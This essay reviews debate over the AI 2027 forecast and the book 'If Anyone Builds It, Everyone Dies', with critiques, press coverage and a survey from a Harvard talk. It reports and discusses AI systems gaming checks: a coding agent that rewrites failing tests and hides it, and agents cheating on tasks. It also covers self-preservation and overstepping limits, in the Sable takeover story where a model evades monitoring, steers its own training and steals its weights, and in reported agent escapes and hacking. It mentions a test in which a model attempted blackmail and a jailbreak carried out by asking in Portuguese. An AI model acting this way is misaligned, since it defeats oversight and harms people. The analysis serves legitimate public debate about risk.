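The forecasters then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. They also assumed progress would speed up along the way, since better AI should help people build the next AI. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the uncertain numbers at random from a range, to get a spread of dates. The median, the date by which half the runs had reached a superhuman coder, fell in 2027 for both forecasters. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2025 to 2039.

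Lifland put more weight on the second model. It starts from a guess about when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds time for skills that RE-Bench does not test, such as handling enormous codebases or working without automatic feedback. The median forecasts from this model were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

After allowing for what the models left out, the three forecasters gave final medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033, all later than 2027. The forecasts assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI down, so someone who expects a slowdown should expect later dates.

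### The growth curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). It covers the code as well as the write-up, and its strongest objection is to the accelerating curve.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. Each takes 90 percent as long as the last, so the total time can never exceed 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months. After n doublings, 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months have passed. The following results start from 15 minutes and leave out the other adjustments.

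| Doublings | Longest task the AI can handle | Months needed with steady doubling | Months needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours (about Jurkovic's threshold) | 45 | 29 |
| 16 | 8 working years (close to Lifland's) | 72 | 37 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 | 43 |
| 50 | 141 billion working years | 225 | 44.8 |

Starting from March 2025, the accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate a value for 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

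The starting point also makes surprisingly little difference. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter adds about 36 doublings. At a steady rate these would take more than 13 years, but on the accelerating curve they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months.

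The model stops using the curve once the AI reaches the required horizon, so it never gets to infinity. Lifland also argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lower the probability of acceleration too, because the case for acceleration is stronger for long tasks. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test, but the date still depends heavily on a judgement about the curve's shape, for which METR's measurements offered little support.

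Lifland's main argument for the curve's shape was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes few new skills, whereas going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks is harder. titotal doubted that this applied to AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. In a later comment, titotal noted that the curve takes the horizon from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so it was hard to see what could cause such a jump.

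In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post on its blog, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had joked that people accused it of relying too heavily on straight lines on graphs. titotal complained of nearly the opposite, that the group's model left METR's straight line without good evidence. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, gave dates ranging from under a year away to never.

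titotal also found that the write-up did not always match the code. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. The graph of AI progress on the *AI 2027* website did not come from the model at all, though Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of it with new results added, as weak evidence for their forecast. titotal made a mistake too, accusing the team of leaving a figure out of the write-up when it was there in a table, and apologised.

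### What the authors changed

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He replied for himself and Kokotajlo, agreeing that the graph was not representative and withdrawing one argument for the accelerating curve. He also promised to make clear that even the "exponential" case accelerates once AI helps with research. They paid titotal $500. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and Lifland put the chance above 10 percent even without the disputed curve. They called their model the best available and challenged others to improve on it.

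titotal thought that a complicated model needs evidence for its complications, and that a simpler one is often better when data are scarce. Lifland thought that leaving out an important factor because nobody had measured it would be worse. He is right that ignoring AI's help with research amounts to guessing that it will be zero. But a reader who sees a simulation with a dozen inputs will probably not realise how many of them are guesses.

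In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. The team's longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December, rejected most of the criticisms but thanked titotal for finding some mistakes.

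The biggest change to the model came in May 2025, when Lifland revised both versions after suggestions from Peter Johnson, moving their medians 15 to 18 months later. Most of the shift came from better accounting for diminishing returns to research. He put the revision online without announcing it and later apologised for not doing so. Readers of the story learned from a note in July that the median had moved a year and a half later. The team replaced the misleading graph in December, about six months after titotal's post.

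### The year in the title

The most likely single year for an event can come well before its median date, because the small chances for many later years can add up to more than half the probability. In Lifland's original version of the second model, for example, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027, but the median was December 2028.

Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 as the most likely year and put it in the title.

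The medians then moved later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved to 2033 in July and then to 2035. Their earlier changes had been much larger. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of around 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

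The team's forecasts moved earlier again in spring 2026. By then the team was forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human programmers than give it up. AI Productivity (2026), a trade site, reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

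Some early coverage was careful. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the work a "detailed fictional scenario" about what could happen. Coverage of the January revision was less accurate. Inc claimed in a headline that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which presented a possibility as a prediction and misstated the story, in which people die in 2030 and only in one ending. The AI Futures Project found that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with figures based on new medians. These newspapers also credited Kokotajlo with results from Lifland's settings, which the project's website displayed by default.

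The Gentle Light's summary of the news contrasted the original date of 2027 for autonomous coding with a new one in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as a possible date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, but readers could easily have concluded that the forecast had moved back by five or more. The team accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

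People who heard about the project through podcasts could also hear a slower forecast. Kokotajlo and Alexander launched the project on Patel's show, and six months later Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, who thought the industry was over-predicting. FutureSearch (2025) responded by pointing out that its forecasters had co-written the supplement and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long, a disagreement among contributors that few people who knew only the story would have guessed.

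### The record so far

Forum members began checking the predictions within months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written that autumn, estimated that events were only about a month behind the scenario and judged its predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated". AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), was less favorable. It found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The project's mid-2026 update put it at 70 to 90 percent.

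In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 70 to 90 percent, it would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028. These dates are rough because progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over research, so a small early delay could grow.

The prediction about AI's help with research was hard to grade. The authors' estimate of that help at the end of 2025 was about the same as their estimate at the beginning, which looks like no progress. But they now thought the earlier estimate had been too high, so AI Futures Project suggested that its forecast's grade was arguably unfair.

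Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported that other forecasters had also overestimated AI progress in 2025. Epoch noted that people can agree on how fast test scores will rise but disagree on when AI will match humans, because some think the tests are a poor measure of ability to do real work. Even perfectly accurate forecasts of test scores would not settle that disagreement.

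AI 2027's story for 2026 includes a 30 percent rise in the stock market and $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain. Readers can check both figures against real markets and companies when the year ends. Its 10,000-person protest looks ambitious, since Trazzi's march in San Francisco in March drew a couple of hundred people at most. In one respect, events moved faster than the story. OpenAI's test models escaped their isolated environment in the summer of 2026, whereas the story's safety team finds only in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it got out. The test models broke into other companies' services, which is a smaller feat than surviving independently, but AI 2027 did not predict it for 2026.

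### What readers could test, and what they were told

AI 2027 gave dates, which made part of its argument much easier to test. Anyone could compare its forecast with how fast AI was actually improving, and within a year its authors published a poor grade for their own predictions. Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI had killed a million people cannot be checked this way.

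The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly test the speed of progress, however, and someone could accept every date up to September 2027 and still expect Agent-4 to behave well. "AI 2027" says its authors would be more hopeful if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, because people would then find it much easier to notice bad goals. After the committee's vote in the race ending, diseases disappear, the economy booms and people laugh at those who predicted disaster, so until 2030 a reader could not easily tell that world from one in which alignment had worked.

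AI 2027's vivid story affected readers long before anyone could check its predictions. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. titotal had meant to ignore the project and wait for its predictions to fail, but wrote a critique because the story kept spreading and some people were basing life decisions on it.

Those visitors did see some caveats. The introduction called the story one of many possible futures, and boxes beside the text explained that the forecast became much less reliable after 2026. One box described the progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess" but said it could plausibly be five times slower or faster. The guess was about how quickly AI would improve once it was good at research, but a reader could easily have thought that 2027 was the median date. The actual median dates, with ranges extending past 2050, were in the supplement.

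On LessWrong, one commenter thought that the authors had tuned the technical details to fit their intuitions, though the forecast "did end up as good propaganda if nothing else". Another replied that propaganda was wrong even for a good cause. Lifland conceded that the supplement did not say prominently how much it relied on judgement-based estimates. He was considering a disclaimer but worried that it would "update non-rationalists too much toward thinking it's useless", and admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a short note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been the year it thought most likely and that its median estimates were later.

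## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on 16 September 2025, five months after *AI 2027*, and took nearly the opposite approach. They gave no dates, because they think the outcome is easier to foresee than the timing. They also had 256 pages, far more room than TIME had allowed Yudkowsky, and they wrote for people who had never opened LessWrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller lists. In a forum post for its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress that January. (So8res is Soares's forum name.)

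### How the forum argument changed

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky's TIME article also made the claim conditional, but near the start it included the words "most likely", which he and Soares left out.

The book begins by arguing that machines smarter than people are possible and on their way, which *AGI Ruin* took for granted. Newcomers need this argument, though forum readers didn't. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and national security site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) summarises the book's reasons: no law of physics requires silicon minds to be less capable than biological ones, some companies openly plan to build superintelligence, and AI could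 speed up AI research. The book explains why intelligence matters so much with a parable in which gods compete to have their own species dominate the Earth. The god of redwoods can't see how an ape will ever reach the Moon when nothing in its metabolism makes rocket fuel.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps a simpler form of the premise that very capable systems will pursue goals. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps because that helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to call this "wanting" to win. They argue that training any system to succeed also trains it to want, and that businesses are already trying to build agents that act on their own. Grace had reported both reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals. Because a chess program has only one goal, the example again makes single-mindedness look like an automatic result of skill.

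The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines actually want things, a question Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss as "between you and your dictionary". The question hardly matters for chess, because Stockfish beats people whether or not it wants to win. It could matter more when a system meets a situation unlike its training, because saying "it wants to win" then predicts what the system will do as well as describing its past games.

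Yudkowsky and Soares spend the most effort on the premise that training does not reliably instil the intended goals. They kept the premise but made much of the argument for it through parables. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) counts about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth in the main chapter on the subject, and more than 1,400 words about Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. With one complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the people. With another, it prefers strange strings of text to conversation. Each complication makes the result harder to predict from what Mink's makers rewarded.

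The book nearly drops Yudkowsky's older forum argument that human values are fragile. He used to stress that a machine could share almost all of them but not value, say, music or novelty, and might then still produce a worthless future. He now plays this down because he thinks present methods are too crude to bring a machine that close to human values, according to an explanation that Max Harms of MIRI quotes in the forum post *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Playing it down made the book's argument simpler and also more pessimistic.

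*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps the premise about resources and shutdown. It says that an AI with strange goals would no more create a world of flourishing people than people would make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, lists the objections the book answers at this point: people might be useful to the AI, or good trading partners, or good pets; some altered kind of human might be useful; or the AI might not care enough to kill anyone. Collier complained that people were already making all of these objections in 2008. The list does not include Grace's objection that the premise depends on goals reaching far into the future.

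Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a much more capable system would defeat humans, whom they compare to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They add that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire and that an AI can copy itself in minutes. They then tell a three-chapter story that replaces Yudkowsky's older one about emailed DNA orders.

In the story, a company called Galvanic has its new model, Sable, think about hard mathematics for sixteen hours overnight. Sable's thoughts drift into a form that the company's monitoring doesn't recognise, and it realises that it could get free. It influences its own training so that the version Galvanic sells will carry on the plan. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the model), take cryptocurrency and rent computers. Sable later releases a virus that gives people cancer, and society gives it more and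 more computing power to look for cures. Sable waits until it no longer needs people before making itself vastly smarter, and then everyone dies.

Christiano had doubted that microscopic machines would come first, as they did in the DNA story. The new version partly addresses his objection, because Sable wins with hacking, money and disease, and gets its microscopic machines afterwards. But a story can't show that each step would work. Kraus pointed out that Galvanic does no real safety testing, that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends, and Kraus doubted that a world with such systems would be so unsuspecting.

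Events the following year gave his doubt some support. By the end of September 2026, agents had escaped from OpenAI, outside investigators had written about it, and Sanders had introduced his bill. People were more alert than they are in the book's Sable scenario, but not alert enough to prevent the escape.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also keeps the premise that there may be no second try, and adds comparisons with space probes, whose faults engineers often discover only after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than their operators can react; and computer security, which has to survive an intelligent attacker. Pope had already disputed the comparison with security. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer one of Christiano's main hopes, that AI could help with alignment research, which the TIME article had met only with the remark about panic. They agree that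 AI could help people see inside AI systems, but say that seeing a problem is not the same as fixing it, and that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust.

### "Grown, not crafted"

The book's second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", explains to newcomers the kind of training that forum readers already knew about. A fairly simple procedure adjusts billions of numbers over months, using trillions of words of text. Nobody can look at 500 billion such numbers and work out how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

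On the book's website, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts modern models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's builders could have said exactly what each number in it meant. Researchers can occasionally do something a little like this for a modern model. When a small model gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.9, the laboratory Transluce found that the word "bigger" had activated parts of the model associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. Suppressing the parts associated with dates and verses produced the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. He and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be.

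Soares had made the argument more briefly in an earlier forum essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He wrote that "when you grow minds" they don't care about what you ask them to, or even what you train them to. He expected them to care about things that happened to correlate with the training signal, "in weird and specific ways". The essay puts the word "grow" and the conclusion about goals in the same sentence. The book first explains how AI is made and reaches that conclusion two chapters later, which makes it easier to see where the argument needs more support.

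If nobody can read an AI's goals or write them in, nobody can be sure they are the right ones. That part of the argument is strong and would justify a good deal of caution by itself, but it doesn't show that the goals are wrong. Parents can't read their children's minds or DNA either, and many of them raise children who share most of their values. Children start out with human brains, though, so this doesn't show that AI will turn out well. To show that an AI's goals would be wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares need the later chapter, which relies heavily on the comparison with evolution.

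Barnett and colleagues attack the comparison much as Pope did. They think training is more like upbringing, and argue that someone raised in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. S.K., a forum member who answered their essay passage by passage, replied that people kept having sex outside marriage in societies that condemned it. Both examples seem right. Upbringing instils some values reliably and others badly, and it would be useful to know in advance which values an AI will pick up.

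Collier had a different objection, that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When these systems have behaved badly, she wrote, their motives have not been very alien. Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier likened Sydney to a jealous ex-girlfriend, and pointed out that companies have since made such open hostility very rare. Harms doubted that she could know Sydney's motives, or that it had any. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, answers that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird", so a system that predicts kind people need not become kind. Yudkowsky had made the same argument to Patel, using the example of actors. It shows that imitation doesn't guarantee kindness, but not that kindness is improbable.

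Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's mind by hand. She remembers him thinking that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. Harms remembers a different argument, that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would find them. On both accounts, Yudkowsky expected hand-written AIs to have the wrong goals too. Growing an AI may make the problem worse, but a reader who knows only the book could easily think that more careful engineering would solve it.

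Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* counters that people craft the parts of AI systems that let them act as agents. People do write the software that connects a model to a web browser or a bank account, but nobody wrote the part of the model that determines how it uses them.

### Whether the book needs a fast takeoff

Collier shares the worry that superintelligence might be catastrophic. Her main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a fast takeoff, which they barely defend. She counted two sentences on it in the introduction. They say humanity gets only one shot, but she thought this followed only if today's systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. Most researchers in the field expect enough continuity between the two to do useful work now. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists explaining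 how to turn lead into gold. Collier thought the real disagreement was about how AI will improve, and that Yudkowsky and Soares should have argued about that.

Harms replied to an earlier version of the review, in which Collier had said that everything else in the book depended on an intelligence explosion, with AIs improving themselves faster and faster. He answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had designed the Sable story to avoid relying on one, since Sable can't improve itself much until people have already lost control. Harms also went through another reviewer Peter Wildeford's list of the book's main points, and found that the first four don't depend on whether progress takes a month or thirty years: machines can surpass people, their minds are opaque, training won't make them reliably nice, and nearly any goal makes power useful.

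To explain the single shot, Harms imagined an asteroid detected too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it would help, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, people can learn from weak AI systems, but a weak system that tries to take over and fails doesn't give them experience with one that could succeed. Harms thought Yudkowsky considered present work insufficient but not irrelevant.

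Collier agreed in the comments that her wording had been inaccurate, saying that she had tried several finer distinctions in her drafts and then chosen the most extreme version. Her article now refers to a fast takeoff and mentions that Yudkowsky denies needing one. But she maintained a narrower claim, that doom can be certain, and not just possible, only if there is a sharp break between the first dangerous system and everything before it. She would happily have endorsed a book arguing that there is an unacceptably high chance we might all die.

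Collier thought the Sable story contained such a break, since the model acquires both the ability and the desire to escape in one night. Another commenter said she had several details wrong: Galvanic's engineers had already built Sable to reason in strings of numbers instead of English, its abilities came from three technical advances, not one, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that models had been thinking about avoiding retraining since 2024. Collier admitted that she should have been more specific about the numbers. A third commenter, who sided with Yudkowsky and Soares on the larger question, thought her point still held because Sable's thinking does change overnight in a way that both makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring.

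Collier also objected to the book's description of an AI's abilities as "deep" and its safeguards as "shallow tricks". She said that, described this way, the safeguards were bound to fail. To test the claim, someone would have to say what a deep safeguard looks like. She also wasn't convinced that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Biologists had told her that the engineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments, and she thought the result would also depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

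Harms then agreed with much of this. He accepted that the book does not show that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said he would "raise an eyebrow" at anyone who became as confident as Yudkowsky by reading it. He hoped the book would persuade people that the danger was extreme and worth acting on.

This exchange was more productive than most of those about Yudkowsky's interviews, and it distinguishes two claims that are both expressed by the phrase "one shot". The first is that people get no second attempt with a system that can take over the world and has the wrong goals. This is true at any takeoff speed, but it is nearly true by definition and leaves open how likely the first attempt is to fail. The stronger claim is that nothing people learn beforehand will be enough. A fast takeoff would be one good reason to believe this, since it would leave little time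 to learn. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the problem is too hard to solve even after years of practice on increasingly capable systems. Their comparisons with probes and reactors are relevant, but engineers have landed probes on Mars and run reactors safely for decades, usually after learning from earlier failures.

Barnett and colleagues go further and deny that there will be any clear moment when the only attempt takes place. They imagine parents using genetic engineering to have cleverer children over many generations. The enhanced people could eventually defeat everyone else, but no single generation would be the critical test, and problems would show up along the way. A LessWrong commenter answered a similar argument by saying that the critical attempt is the first one in which failure would mean people lose control. Gradual progress doesn't remove that point and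 may make it harder to recognise, so it helps only if people are correcting mistakes faster than they are giving up power.

### The condition missing from the title

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, thought the first two parts of the book were the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. He was surprised that nobody had written such a book before. He thought the third part, on what to do, was pretty bad and suggested that readers skip it. He would happily recommend the book to lay readers, although it had not persuaded him of its thesis.

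Shlegeris's main objection was that Yudkowsky and Soares keep switching between two claims. He had a lot of sympathy for something like the first, that superintelligence built with today's methods in today's world would kill everyone. The title's claim drops that condition. Shlegeris argued that nobody will build superintelligence in today's world, and that by the time anyone can, researchers may have worked for years with very capable AI systems and seen them do noticeably bad things. To defend the title's claim, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue either that superintelligence will arrive before much has changed or that the changes won't help. Shlegeris thought they believed the latter and said almost nothing to support it.

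Harms agreed that defending the title by pointing to today's techniques would be "dumb", since the outcome depends on how good people are at alignment when superintelligence arrives. Another commenter suggested limiting the claim to anyone building it soon. This would have been accurate and added only one word, but it leaves open how soon, which is what the specialists disagree about. A year later, Soares moved some way towards his critics in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, where he called everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

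Shlegeris's objection also affects what people should do. Only a ban makes sense if nothing learned along the way will help, but if there will be many chances to reduce the risk, it is worth preparing to use them. He thought most effort should go into that preparation. He still wanted the public to demand that AI companies keep the probability of extinction extremely low, which he thought they were not on course to do. A reader could therefore be frightened by the first part of the book, reject the last part, and end up with roughly the views of a typical alignment researcher.

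### The charge that nothing could prove it wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work with AI, so a ban would hurt them. Barnett had also written the comment on MIRI's communications plan that called MIRI's theories unfalsifiable. In their essay, they argue that no observation of today's systems can count against a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

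Yudkowsky and Soares say that the models' friendliness shows little, because companies have repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, they argue, but nobody should believe this without some evidence. The comparison leaves out the training. If an office fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, bringing them would be very weak evidence of generosity, though it still wouldn't be evidence of poison.

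On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current systems, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of alien drives predicts such cases. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all thoroughly human. S.K. replied with a stranger example, a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them. S.K. also asked why human drives should reassure anyone, given what ordinary Germans came to support under the Nazis. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, so an AI doesn't have to be alien to be a threat.

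S.K. said that present AIs have not plotted to kill people because none could take over or survive without people, so they would gain nothing by trying. This may be correct, but it means that good behaviour can't count as evidence against the theory until an AI is strong enough to take over, which is what the critics were complaining about.

A LessWrong commenter gave the best answer, arguing that a prediction can be tested only against a rival that predicts something different. The commenter imagined people arguing over whether a fire will kill a dog. Those who expect the dog to die have made plenty of testable predictions against anyone who says the fire will go out, but none against someone who agrees that it will burn hotter and thinks the dog will somehow survive. Similarly, people who feared AI predicted that it would become general and act as an agent, while many sceptics expected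 neither. They have no early test against a critic who also expects powerful agents but thinks things will go well, and the critic has no early test against them.

Another commenter denied that the situation is so symmetrical. Observation could refute a theory that the sky is green, or a theory that it is not, but not a theory that it could be either. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what a superintelligence would do is like the first theory, since it is definite and may one day be tested. Their account of how AI will behave before then is closer to the third, because both polite and hostile chatbots fit it. The critics are therefore right that the book offers few tests in time to be useful. This is a good reason to doubt anyone's near-certainty, including the confidence of Barnett and colleagues that companies can keep finding and fixing problems once AI is much stronger.

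At least one of Yudkowsky's older predictions was testable, and it failed. Collier recalled that Yudkowsky expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. The failure makes a fast takeoff less likely, but it barely affected his conclusion. Criticizing him for this seems fairer than saying he never made predictions.

Events since then have weakened the critics' case. In the anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. They cite Patel's account of swarms that worked together to cheat on tasks, get resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality. The premise about instrumental convergence predicts much of this, and it is now harder to cite the good behavior of everyday chatbots as reassurance. But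 the critics had named cheating as one of the more plausible future risks, and the agents also debated, pressured one another and chose leaders, which is recognizably human behavior. The episode is better evidence that AI systems will seek resources than that their goals are incomprehensible, and it is little evidence either way on whether they would kill everyone.

### Press reviews, and what one short book made easier

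Newspaper and magazine reviewers disagreed about both the book's style and its argument. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found it clear, Ian Leslie of the Observer thought it "a lot of fun", and Jacob Aron of New Scientist called it extremely readable. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, and Adam Becker of the Atlantic called it rambling and condescending. Tom Whipple of the Times found the argument's claims credible and could see no way out. Aron thought the argument fatally flawed, Leslie was unconvinced, and Becker found no scientific case. Gary Marcus wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that things were worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the book suggested. Steven Levy of Wired thought the scenarios too bizarre to be true but couldn't be sure. Aron and Leslie praised the writing without accepting the argument, so praise for the style is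 weak evidence that the book persuaded anyone.

The book at least gave critics a definite text to review, whereas people who disagreed about a podcast had first had to work out what Yudkowsky meant. Barnett and colleagues complained that there had never been a standard argument to answer, or a single text on which worried researchers agreed, and said that the book came closest. Collier could count its sentences on fast takeoff, and her opponents could cite page numbers to correct her.

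In 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours made a video retelling the book's Sable story. Its companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to an explanation of what the video changed and why, and to several critiques, including the one by Barnett and colleagues and Pope's earlier post on evolution. Viewers had to click through to find the critiques, but Bankless listeners had heard only a couple of names.

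*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses current examples to make the old argument less abstract. Companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the refusals. The book uses the case to explain how a safeguard can work in the situations its makers tested and fail in others. The example is easier to follow than a general statement about training and new environments, and readers can check that it happened. But it is a fault in a weak system, and companies can work on it, so it supports the claim that better methods are needed more than the claim that no method will be good enough.

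The policy is much more explicit than in the forum version, where Yudkowsky had hoped that the first group to have a powerful AI would somehow stop the rest. He and Soares now want a treaty barring anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Governments would also ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and would be ready to destroy a rogue data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear war. The ban might last for decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using some of that time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. They recommend that governments not ready to go so far at least prepare so that they can stop later.

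Collier wrote that more mainstream safety organisations thought such limits would "tank the global economy". Harms found this strange because eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, few people keep that many at home, and the proposal would let people keep using today's chatbots and make exceptions for medical AI. He argued that giving up future growth is different from making people poorer. One commenter replied that more than 10 percent of the value of America's 500 largest listed companies depended on AI, and expected a large market crash and perhaps a small recession. Another thought that slower growth would keep much of humanity poor for longer, but still agreed that nobody should build superintelligence.

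## A Harvard book talk that surveyed its audience before and after

Reviews could not show whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* changed anyone's mind, but a poll measured the effect of a talk about it on one audience, at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026, six months after publication. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares people's anonymous answers from just before and just after the event.

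Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. Pope and Collier had made a similar argument.

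*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes the talk. Soares began with mad scientists who breed very clever razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. He again used contraception to show how training can instil the wrong goal, and added a newer example in which a coding agent that has to fix a failing program sometimes changes the tests instead. If the user objects, the agent apologises profusely and sometimes does it again, but hides it better. Soares also pointed out that the book's title "starts with 'If,'" and complained that many people think the book says we are doomed.

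The main survey question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95. They also said how confident they were and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction. After the talk, they said how much they had already heard about the arguments. Of about 180 people who came, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

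### How the answers changed

The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. With ranges this wide, the median can jump 20 points when a few people cross a boundary, so the mean is a better measure of the size of the change. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

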